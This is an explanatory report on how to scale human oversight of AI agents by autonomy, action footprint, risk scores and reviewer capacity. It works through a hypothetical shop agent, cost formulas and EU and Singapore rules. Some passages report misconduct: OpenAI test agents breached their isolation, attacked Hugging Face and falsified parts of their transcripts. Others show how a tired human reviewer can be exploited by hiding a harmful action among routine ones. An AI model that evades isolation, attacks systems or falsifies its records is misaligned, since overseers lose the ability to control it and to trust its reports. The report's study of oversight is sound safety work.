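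At every level, 300 customers receive an email that nobody can unsend, and the shop promises up to $3,000. Impact matters in the scheme only in the advice about when to use each level. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think level 5 may be justified if the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world. They treat the agent's tools as part of a separate property, *agency*. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

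"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests measuring autonomy by letting the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then giving it more help each round until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. The paper aims to keep autonomy separate from capability, but this test partly measures capability. An agent that makes many mistakes will need more help and get a lower level, whatever role its developer intended for the user.

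*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. This makes sense when agents do the same work, but a level 5 agent that only sends meeting reminders hardly needs closer checks than a level 4 agent that can delete customer records.

### Taxonomies that include impact

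Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale has six grades and follows the one engineers use for self-driving cars. They account for impact under *efficacy*, an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. They grade efficacy from 0 to 5, based on both how much the agent can affect its environment and what kind of environment it is.

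| Causal impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent in a mediated environment, such as a financial adviser that recommends trades, affects the world only through people who act on its output. An agent in a physical environment handles tangible objects directly.

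The shop's agent is hard to place in this table. It refunds money and cancels orders by itself, so its environment isn't mediated, but it never touches a tangible object. The grades also describe what an agent might do, so a day of reading orders and a day of sending mass emails get the same grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the table as a rough guide for use before deployment, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. With scale and reversibility added, the table would come close to a forecast of the agent's footprint.

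They also connect the two dimensions. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its goals are robustly aligned with human ones and its capabilities are very limited, because the people responsible lose control of a fully autonomous agent.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) includes impact in the autonomy score itself. Its method rates five attributes as lower, middle or higher by reading an agent's orchestration code, without running the agent. This code connects a language model to its tools and passes along the model's output.

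| Part | Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Impact | Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Oversight | Orchestration | Steps fixed in advance | No set end |
| Oversight | Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
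| Oversight | Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Many of the ratings come from specific settings. In AutoGen, an open-source framework, one setting determines whether an agent always waits for human input, waits only before it ends, or never waits. Three researchers rated ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight could run arbitrary code, seven worked in an unconstrained environment, and seven never consulted the user. Five had all three properties.

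On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the raters reached 0.65 for human involvement and 0.30 for actions. They agreed least about actions, the attribute closest to a footprint. Developers often add their own tools outside the framework, which makes it hard to see from the code what an agent can do. Even a perfect reading of the code would not show the size of an agent's actions, since a tool that refunds $5 and one that refunds $5,000 can look almost the same.

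Code inspection is still useful before an agent is deployed, when no log exists. It can also reveal disabled safeguards. Cihon and colleagues found that most applications kept AutoGen's default settings, but one, Composio, consistently ran agents' code outside the framework's protected container.

### The same mailing from two agents

Suppose two shops each send the discount email to 300 customers. In one, an employee directs a level 1 agent, while in the other a level 5 agent decides everything. The footprints are identical, but most people would want to watch the second agent more closely.

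The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as factors in how severe a failure would be. It treats autonomy as a factor in how likely a failure is, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. In the terms used earlier, footprint helps estimate the consequence *c*, and autonomy helps estimate the failure probability *p*. If a mistake in the mailing costs $3,000, and the chance of one is 2% when the employee directs it and 10% when the agent decides, the expected loss is $60 in the first case and $300 in the second.

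More autonomy doesn't always raise *p*. Employees choose wrong mailing lists too, and Feng and colleagues point out that users can introduce errors when the information is too complex for them to follow. If the shop has enough cases, it should therefore compare its error rates at different levels of autonomy.

If *p* is low because an employee approves every mailing, the shop can't use that figure to justify dropping the approval. It needs to estimate how often the agent's proposals are wrong before anyone checks them, which it can do from the proposals that employees reject or correct.

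### Autonomy and risk in Anthropic's tool calls

In its February 2026 study, the source of the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, Anthropic also had Claude score the 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy. The calls were sampled from customers' agents that used the company's public API. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a score of 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. An autonomy score was low if the agent seemed to follow explicit instructions and high if it seemed to act independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores.

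About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic listed these groups as examples of higher risk.

| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
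| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for people who ask | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire-safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The riskiest group of calls may contain no real thefts. Anthropic believes many of these calls came from security tests, but it couldn't tell tests from real use. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades that other agents ordered took place. The ranking therefore partly reflects what people choose to test.

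The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. The true figure would be higher, though, if a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work later, which might happen where Anthropic can't see it. An operator would most like to know whether the irreversible calls were the ones with a person involved, but the percentages describe the whole sample and don't show this.

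Because the study scored calls in isolation, it would also have missed a mailing that an agent split into 60 small emails. The sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls. To protect privacy, the analysis leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use by a single company would not appear at all. The study supports the claim that most calls to one company's models in early 2026 were low-risk, but it is a poor guide to how bad the rare high-risk calls are.

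Anthropic tracked whole sessions in Claude Code and found that the agent's autonomy varied with users' experience, even though the product stayed the same. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though people who continue for 750 sessions may differ from those who quit early. An operator that grades its agent's autonomy at installation should grade it again a few months later.

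### Harm that leaves a small footprint

An agent's footprint can miss harm it causes, most clearly when the agent gives bad advice. If the shop's agent wrongly tells a manager that a product is about to sell out, the manager may place an $8,000 order that the shop doesn't need. The agent itself changed nothing outside the conversation, so its footprint doesn't include the order. IMDA describes an automated version, in which one agent makes up a stock figure and later steps order too much or too little because of it.

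An agent with a small footprint can also cause harm slowly, through flawed research. Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels of autonomy with an agent that writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At every level, the agent changes little beyond its user's computer. If it chooses a bad dataset, the harm depends on who relies on the report and might take years to appear.

An agent can also gain access without changing anything. Reading the token that made the PocketOS deletion possible would have been an R0 action. IMDA warns that access to sensitive data becomes riskier if an agent has memory that lasts between sessions. An agent that reads 40 new order records each morning and remembers them will have accumulated roughly 1,200 after a month, although no single day's reading looks unusual.

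The shop's log of what the agent has read helps track the access the agent has gathered. The shop can also grade each recommendation by the decision that depends on it. A recommendation to order $8,000 of stock would then get the same money grade as placing the order, unless someone checks the stock figure independently. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and human reviewers make the final decision. This keeps the agents' direct footprint small, but it prevents harm only if the reviewers look at the underlying documents.

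A more general objection is that an agent's past footprint may not predict its next one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run a small vending business in its office. The first attempt lost money. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially in a later attempt with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent as chief executive. But that record depended partly on who the customers were. When the same system went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

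Even in unchanging conditions, an agent takes serious actions too rarely to build up much of a record. Suppose the shop's agent makes eight irreversible calls a day and goes 30 days, or 240 calls, without a mistake. An agent that gets one in 80 of these calls wrong would make three mistakes a month on average, but if the mistakes are independent, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of a month without any. Yet IMDA notes that people are especially likely to over-trust an automated system after it has performed reliably.

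In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and roughly 700 took part in the attack. They had been in contact for about three days before it began. An operator who measured only changes outside OpenAI would probably have recorded little during those days, and a forecast of those changes based on the agents' intended access would have been close to zero.

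### Capability, dispositions and permissions

Another option is to base oversight on an agent's capabilities. Feng and colleagues describe how safety frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds, such as whether a model can complete certain multi-step tasks by itself. A developer can test for this before the model has affected anyone, and the result is relevant to the risks of bad advice and accumulated access as well as visible changes.

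Feng and colleagues object that a pass-or-fail threshold can exaggerate differences. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails the same test because it stops to ask for approval. The framework might rate the level 4 agent safer, even though a user could remove the difference with one click. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different effects depending on its tools and surroundings. Rules that don't account for this will burden harmless uses or protect too little against dangerous ones.

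For the shop, the main drawback of using capability is that it doesn't vary from one action to the next. The same agent reads orders and deletes customer records, so an employee can't use its capability to choose which of the day's 1,000 calls to check.

Another approach is to look for evidence of the agent's *dispositions*, meaning what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. Two agents with the same skill and permissions can differ greatly in whether they stop when they meet an access restriction. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, including how training and deployment produced them. METR would prefer independent researchers to do these investigations or at least review them.

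Such evidence is valuable but hard to get. The Decoder's early account, based on a report by OpenAI, was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A shop can't run an inquiry like this, so it depends on what the model's developer publishes. It can at least take its footprint records from systems that its agent has no permission to edit.

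Defenders of footprint-based oversight can reasonably reply that an operator can limit the footprint in advance. The shop, for example, caps unapproved refunds at $2,000 a day, so it knows the most it can lose that way without knowing how capable the agent is or what goals it has. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, and it prefers access controls that make a tool unavailable over instructions not to use it. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, applies the idea to agents built into other companies' software, which by default can act only within that software.

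*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds the distinction between permission and autonomy into its levels. At A2, an agent may take a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms it. At A3, it may act alone, but only within limits on its authority. The shop's agent could have A3 for refunds up to $200 and A2 for larger ones. If it also had no permission to delete customer records, action 6 would be impossible, whatever the agent decided.

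This reply works only if the limits hold. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated, and PocketOS never intended its token to delete anything. IMDA observes that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do there, so a list of approved tools is a poor guide to its reach. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises operators to test the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions.

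An agent's capability and dispositions matter most as evidence of whether its limits will hold. An agent of modest capability with a firm spending cap needs little more than the cap and an occasional check of its log. If a highly capable agent has a record of working around obstacles, someone should monitor the limits, even when its measured footprint is zero. Limits on tools don't prevent bad advice, so someone still needs to check the content of any advice the agent gives.

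### What the EU and Singapore expect

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight leaves room for considering an agent's footprint, though the Act doesn't use that idea. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires oversight of a high-risk system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much.

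Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. This fits Anthropic's advice that policymakers ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than prescribe particular steps. But the power to reverse the output doesn't help once an irreversible action has happened, so an operator could reasonably read the article as requiring a chance to stop such an action beforehand.

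Article 14 will start to apply on the same dates as the logging duties, beginning on 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*.

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Their classification depends mainly on whether they are part of a regulated product or have an intended use that the Act lists. An agent with a small footprint can therefore be high-risk when one with a larger footprint is not. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk, although a ranking changes nothing outside the company until somebody acts on it. The shop's agent could delete 2,000 customer records and probably still not be high-risk.

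The Act's approach makes sense for harms that a footprint misses, such as when a biased ranking costs people jobs but leaves no trace outside the employer's systems. But the Act classifies a system by its intended use, and agents can change what they do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that its oversight rules suit agents poorly because people build agents to work largely on their own. *AI Agents Under EU Law* goes further and concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A regular footprint record would help a provider notice some of this drift, such as a steady rise in the number of people the agent contacts.

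Singapore's framework is much closer to footprint-based oversight. MDDI's announcement of 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance to organisations, so it creates no legal duty by itself. Version 1.5, which IMDA published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It also suggests letting users add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

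The framework's examples of irreversible actions include deleting data permanently, sending communications and making payments. If the shop followed these literally, its agent would need approval for the $120 refund, the discount email and the deletion. It would probably need approval for the supplier cancellation too, because the framework treats actions that may create liability as high-stakes. Only reading orders and editing shipping notes would not need approval. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would need approval for every reply, which would defeat its purpose. Elsewhere, the framework describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, and the shop could set a similar threshold for the number of email recipients.

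The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a software company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
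| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

The case study reports lower licensing costs but no error rates, so it can't show whether tasks are in the right groups. The classification of access requests looks doubtful. Dayos treats them as fully reversible, but granting one usually changes someone's permissions, and permission changes are in the last group, which the agent may not touch. If an audit finds a mistaken grant after two weeks, an engineer can withdraw the access, but the person will still know what they read in that time.

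## Turning the scores into an oversight level

Dayos used judgement to assign an oversight level to each type of request. An operator can also calculate a level for each action by comparing the cost of a check with the harm it would prevent. An automated check on a small refund may cost more than it saves, while a person who spends a minute reviewing a proposed deletion may save the shop weeks of work.

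### The rule and the six actions

CASEL, the controller that Zhang and colleagues propose, chooses the check with the lowest sum of remaining expected harm and checking cost:

J = γpc + λk + μq

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | Total expected cost of handling the action with this check |
| p | Chance that the action is wrong |
| c | Harm if it is wrong, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | Share of errors that the check leaves in place (1 means no check) |
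| k | Computing cost of the check |
| q | Interaction cost, the burden on people |
| λ, μ | Weights that convert k and q into the same units as harm |

With λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015, the three oversight levels have these costs.

| Oversight level | γ | k | q | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run directly, review a sample later | 1 | 0 | 0 | pc |
| Automated check ("verification") | 0.42 | 1 | 0 | 0.42pc + 0.02 |
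| Human approval | 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 0.04pc + 0.05375 |

Verification costs less than running the action directly when 0.42pc + 0.02 is below pc, which happens when pc is above 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.034. Approval costs less than verification when pc is above 0.03375 / 0.38, or about 0.089. Suppose each of the shop's six actions has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| No. | Action | c | J if run directly | J if verified | J if approved | Level |
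|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 40 order records | 0.02 | **0.0020** | 0.0208 | 0.0538 | Direct |
| 2 | Edits a shipping note | 0.05 | **0.0050** | 0.0221 | 0.0540 | Direct |
| 3 | Refunds $120 | 0.10 | **0.0100** | 0.0242 | 0.0542 | Direct |
| 4 | Emails 300 customers | 0.60 | 0.0600 | **0.0452** | 0.0562 | Verification |
| 5 | Cancels an $8,000 order | 0.40 | 0.0400 | **0.0368** | 0.0554 | Verification |
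| 6 | Deletes 2,000 records | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0578 | **0.0574** | Approval |

The deletion barely qualifies for approval, since the rule would assign it an automated check if its chance of being wrong were 9.8%. The discount email is also sensitive to p. At 20%, its expected harm is 0.12, while verification costs 0.0704 and approval 0.0586, so the email moves to approval. The next table shows where each of the larger actions changes level.

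| Action | Verification if p is above | Approval if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3, refund | 34% | 89% |
| 4, discount email | 6% | 15% |
| 5, cancelled order | 9% | 22% |
| 6, deleted records | 4% | 10% |

An operator therefore doesn't need a precise p for most actions. For the refund, the operator only needs to know that the agent is right more than two-thirds of the time, but for the deletion, the difference between 9% and 11% changes the result.

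In CASEL, an action's reversibility determines which checks are possible but doesn't change c. A reversible change can go through a *sandbox*, a trial run in an isolated copy of the system, which leaves 15% of errors and requires very little human involvement. With the same weights, a sandbox is preferable to verification once pc passes about 0.047. An irreversible action, such as sending an email to real customers, can't be sandboxed, which leaves only the weaker automated check and the more demanding human one. CASEL can also have the agent ask a question when the request itself is unclear, because neither checking the action nor trying it in a sandbox can reveal what the user meant.

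The rule judges each action alone, although one unnoticed error often leads to others. Darapaneni and colleagues include this in a simple model of how many actions to review. If a share a of the actions goes ahead without review, the average cost per action is

T(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where r is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly unreviewed errors build on one another. When β is zero, the answer is all or nothing: review everything if h exceeds r, and nothing otherwise. When errors spread, some review is worthwhile even if each action is cheap to get wrong. In their example, harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and the best policy reviews roughly a fifth of the actions. The figures are illustrative, but they support keeping a sample review for actions 1 to 3.

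### Choosing c and estimating p

The shop sets the six values of c by judgement, using its footprint scores as a guide. The classes and grades are ordinal, so no calculation can turn "R4, 300 people, up to $3,000" into 0.60.

Dollar amounts alone don't determine the scores either. If 0.90 stands for the $5,800 that a mistaken deletion costs, the mailing's $3,000 corresponds to about 0.47 and the cancellation's $400 fee to about 0.06. At 0.06, the cancellation would run with no check. Its score of 0.40 is reasonable only if the shop believes late deliveries and an annoyed supplier would cost several times the fee, and the shop should record that reason next to the score.

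Zhang and colleagues suggest a more orderly procedure. The operator gives each tool a fixed severity, based on facts such as whether it can write data or transfer value. The software multiplies this by a factor for scope, such as the number of records or the amount, and limits the resulting score to between 0 and 1. For example, if the bulk email tool has a severity of 0.3 and a mailing to 300 people has a scope factor of 2, the score is 0.6. The scope factor should use running totals, so that splitting a mailing doesn't lower its score.

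Careful people will still disagree. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 actions by coding agents while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, and Turan deliberately chose many hard cases. But a gap that wide would move plenty of actions across the thresholds.

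An operator can at least measure the chance of error, p. A model's raw confidence score is usually not a probability, so the operator has to *calibrate* it by checking how often past actions with similar scores were wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using such performance records to decide when to relax approval requirements. A few weeks of records may be enough for common actions such as refunds, but the shop will probably never have enough cases for mass deletions.

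CASEL includes an optional statistical test that shows how much evidence "enough" can be. Before letting all actions below some risk score run directly, the operator requires

average harm in past cases + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ ε

where n is the number of past cases below that score, K is the number of cut-offs under consideration, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and ε is the highest acceptable average harm. The square root is a safety margin for luck. With 20 cut-offs and δ at 10%, 240 past cases give a margin of 0.105, which is more than the estimated harm of any of the six actions. Getting the margin down to 0.01 takes about 26,500 cases. The cases also have to be independent and resemble future ones, which rules out using every step of the same long task.

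### What a check really costs

The weights λ and μ make little sense if read as prices. If a c of 0.90 stands for $5,800, a full unit of harm is about $6,440. On that scale, one automated check costs $129 and one human approval costs $346, whereas thirty seconds of an employee's time costs about 29 cents at $35 an hour.

Realistic prices create a different problem, which is that too many actions need approval. Suppose approval costs $5, including the interruption, and an automated check costs 51 cents. All six actions would then go to a person, even the order lookups, and at 1,000 calls a day, approving them would be the full-time job the rule was supposed to avoid. The price of one approval doesn't account for the limit on how many careful approvals a person can give in a day. It is therefore better to use the weights to ration attention. The shop could run the rule over last month's log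 and raise the weights until its staff have time for all the approvals.

Zhang and colleagues used the weights in much this way. They multiplied both weights by about 0.58 to give every method in their simulation the same computing budget. This lowers the thresholds to roughly 0.020 and 0.052, so the discount email would need approval even if p were 10%.

The total also depends on how often each kind of action comes up. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the oversight cost of a case as the cost of handling every decision automatically, plus the extra cost of each decision that goes to a person. If an automatic decision costs 1 cent and a human one 30 cents, a day with 1,000 calls and eight approvals costs $12.32. With 80 approvals, it costs $33.20.

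A small penalty for asking questions can have much of the effect of a large one, so an operator who wants fewer interruptions may not need to raise μ by much. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent can search for missing information or ask a person for it. When the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, the best policy is to ask at once. At a penalty of 3 the agent should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six.

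The rule also assumes that γ for approval stays at 0.04 however many requests a person handles. Turan models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss 30% of errors at the fortieth request. If the deletion were that request, J would be 0.0808 for approval and 0.0578 for the automated check. In Turan's simulation with this capacity, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions, while sending 64% of actions let through 42% of them.

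That result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan presents it that way. The rates are high partly because the guard was poor at separating dangerous actions from harmless ones. An operator needs measured catch rates to find the best point. Still, the model is a good reason to count approvals per person per day, and to treat γ as rising when the count is high. It also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for approval, a harmful action hidden among 50 routine ones got through 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, no harmful action got through until the attacker used about 100 routine actions.

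### How the rule performed in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL on simulated tasks of 20 actions each, with 6,000 tasks in each of 20 repetitions. 58% of the actions only read data, 28% were reversible changes and 14% were irreversible. A task counted as harmful if at least one action went wrong with a consequence of 0.45 or more. All the methods below used the same amount of computing, except for the version with no checks.

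| Method | Harmful tasks | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Check the actions with the highest p | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Check the actions with the highest c | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Check the actions with the highest pc | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL without reversibility-based routing | 15.53% | 0.194 | 0% |
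| CASEL with a cumulative risk budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

CASEL cut the share of harmful tasks to 7.02%, compared with 14.75% for a gate that considers only how likely an action is to be wrong. Ranking actions by pc alone reduced harm slightly more, but CASEL needed about 30% fewer approvals. In 1,000 calls with this mix, a person would handle 87 requests instead of 126. An operator with enough staff to handle the extra requests could use the simple ranking instead.

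The version without reversibility-based routing did about as badly as the uncertainty gate. Its name is a little misleading, because it also lost the sandbox and human approval, leaving only verification. The simulator assumes that those two checks remove far more errors than verification does. The result shows that strong checks for serious actions matter if they work as well as assumed, but it doesn't isolate the value of grading reversibility.

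The cumulative budget set a limit on each task's total expected harm and stopped direct execution when the task reached it. Harm rose because tasks tended to reach the limit late, so the extra checks fell on whatever came next, often a low-risk action. The shop's running totals of people and money work differently. They raise the grade only of actions that add to the same mailing or refund bill, so order lookups are unaffected.

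All of these figures depend on assumed values of γ. Nobody measured how many errors a real automated check or a real approver would catch. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's share of harmful tasks tripled to 21.0%. Halving its estimates of p raised the share to 16.6%, and halving its estimates of c raised it to 18.8%. CASEL still did better than the uncertainty gate each time, so the simulation is reasonable evidence for preferring CASEL, but it gives almost no indication of how much harm would remain.

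Unclear requests were a separate weakness. When the researchers made 10% of the actions ambiguous, letting CASEL ask a question first reduced the share of harmful tasks from 19.1% to 8.4%. They assumed that a question resolves 95% of errors caused by ambiguity and that approval resolves half, presumably because the person approving an action may not know what the user meant.

### Checking only the steps that change something

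A much simpler rule, which needs no p or c, is to confirm only the steps that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *SABER*. They studied three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks, and compared each run with a successful one. State-changing steps made up only 14–18% of the total. Each additional deviation in the number of those steps cut the odds of success by 55–96%, depending on the model and the type of task, compared with 1–19% for a deviation in the other steps.

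The 90% cut applies to the odds of success, not the probability. An agent that succeeds three times out of four has odds of 3 to 1, and a 90% cut leaves odds of 0.3 to 1, or a 23% chance of success. The finding also partly reflects how τ-bench scores runs. It judges a run largely by the final contents of the database, so one booking too many or too few nearly always means failure. A wrong lookup causes failure by leading to a wrong change later, and the analysis attributes the failure to the change.

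SABER, the resulting safeguard, describes each proposed change in plain language and waits for the user to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before the change and trims old material from the conversation. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, SABER raised the success rate of one Qwen model from 58.5% to 78.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.1% to 80.3% and GPT-5 from 78.9% to 82.0%. On the corrected retail tasks, Claude's success rate fell slightly. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, reminders alone and confirmations alone each added about ten points, and the two together added about 20. Reminders take none of the user's time, so an operator should probably try them first.

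The "user" who confirmed each step was another language model. It had the details of what the customer wanted and never got bored, so the results are little evidence of how an employee would do when confirming the hundredth change of the day.

CASEL's simulation included a version of this rule that verified every state-changing action and no others. It resulted in harm in 15.47% of tasks, the same as verifying everything, with 42% of the computation. The match was inevitable because reads almost never counted as serious in the simulator. Verifying everything did let more tasks finish without any error, 59% compared with 44%. For the shop, the rule would mean confirming 140 to 180 of 1,000 daily calls, which would take someone at least 70 minutes a day. The rule is a good starting point for an operator that has no estimates of p and c yet, but keeping it would take a lot of staff time, much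 of it spent on shipping notes and small refunds.

### Adjusting caution to a target rate

Both CASEL and SABER fix the amount of caution in advance. *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, the method that Overman and Bayati developed from attainable utility preservation, adjusts it as results come in. Several overseers, which can be weaker models or simple scoring rules, give a number to each action the agent is considering and to a safe baseline, such as leaving a draft. The penalty for action a is the total difference between the two sets of scores:

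penalty(a) = Σ |gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(baseline)|

Here gᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

usefulness(a) − w × penalty(a)

where w is the current level of caution. Suppose the agent rates sending the discount email at 8 for usefulness and drafting it at 5. Three overseers give the sent email 6, 3 and 7, and the draft 9, 8 and 8, so the penalty is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If w is 0.2, sending is worth 8 − 1.8 = 6.2 and the email goes out. If w is 0.4, it is worth 4.4 and the agent leaves a draft.

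After each action, the method updates w:

new w = w + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, α is the operator's target rate, and η is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η at 0.1, one violation raises w by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel out one violation, so w stays level only when one action in 20 is a violation.

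Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((w* − w₀)/η + 1) / n

where w₀ is the starting level of caution and w* is the level at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If w* is 0.33 and w₀ is 0, the second part is about 4.3/n. The 5% target therefore guarantees a rate of at most 9.3% over the first 100 actions and 5.4% over the first 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if somebody chooses them to cause trouble. It does require that the baseline never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action differently from the baseline. If all of them give a harmful action the same scores as the draft, its penalty is zero and no amount of caution will stop it.

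The researchers tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers running on a smaller model each watched for one type of wrongdoing. The table averages ten runs of one game, each 100 steps long, and counts only violations that the agent could have avoided by choosing another option.

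| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates are close to the targets, and the agent lost no reward at the loosest target. However, a separate set of calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged every option for violations during play, and the method used those judgements to find the safest option and to calculate the loss. An office has no comparable source of immediate judgements. In a second test, on coding tasks where the agent sometimes had instructions to do harm, the actual rates also stayed near the targets.

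The shop could use this method for errors that are frequent, minor and quick to show up, such as telling a customer the wrong opening hours. Slow feedback weakens the guarantee. If the loss from an action can take up to D further actions to appear, the bound after n actions is larger by D/n. Complaints about a discount code can take 30 days to arrive. At 1,000 calls a day, that is a delay of 30,000 calls, and D/n would take 600 days to fall to five percentage points.

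### Why an average rate doesn't prevent a catastrophe

Multiplying the bound by n gives a limit on the number of violations. In the example with w* at 0.33, the limit is αn + 4.3, so even a target of zero allows four violations. That is tolerable for minor harms such as rude emails, but not for severe ones such as losing the customer database.

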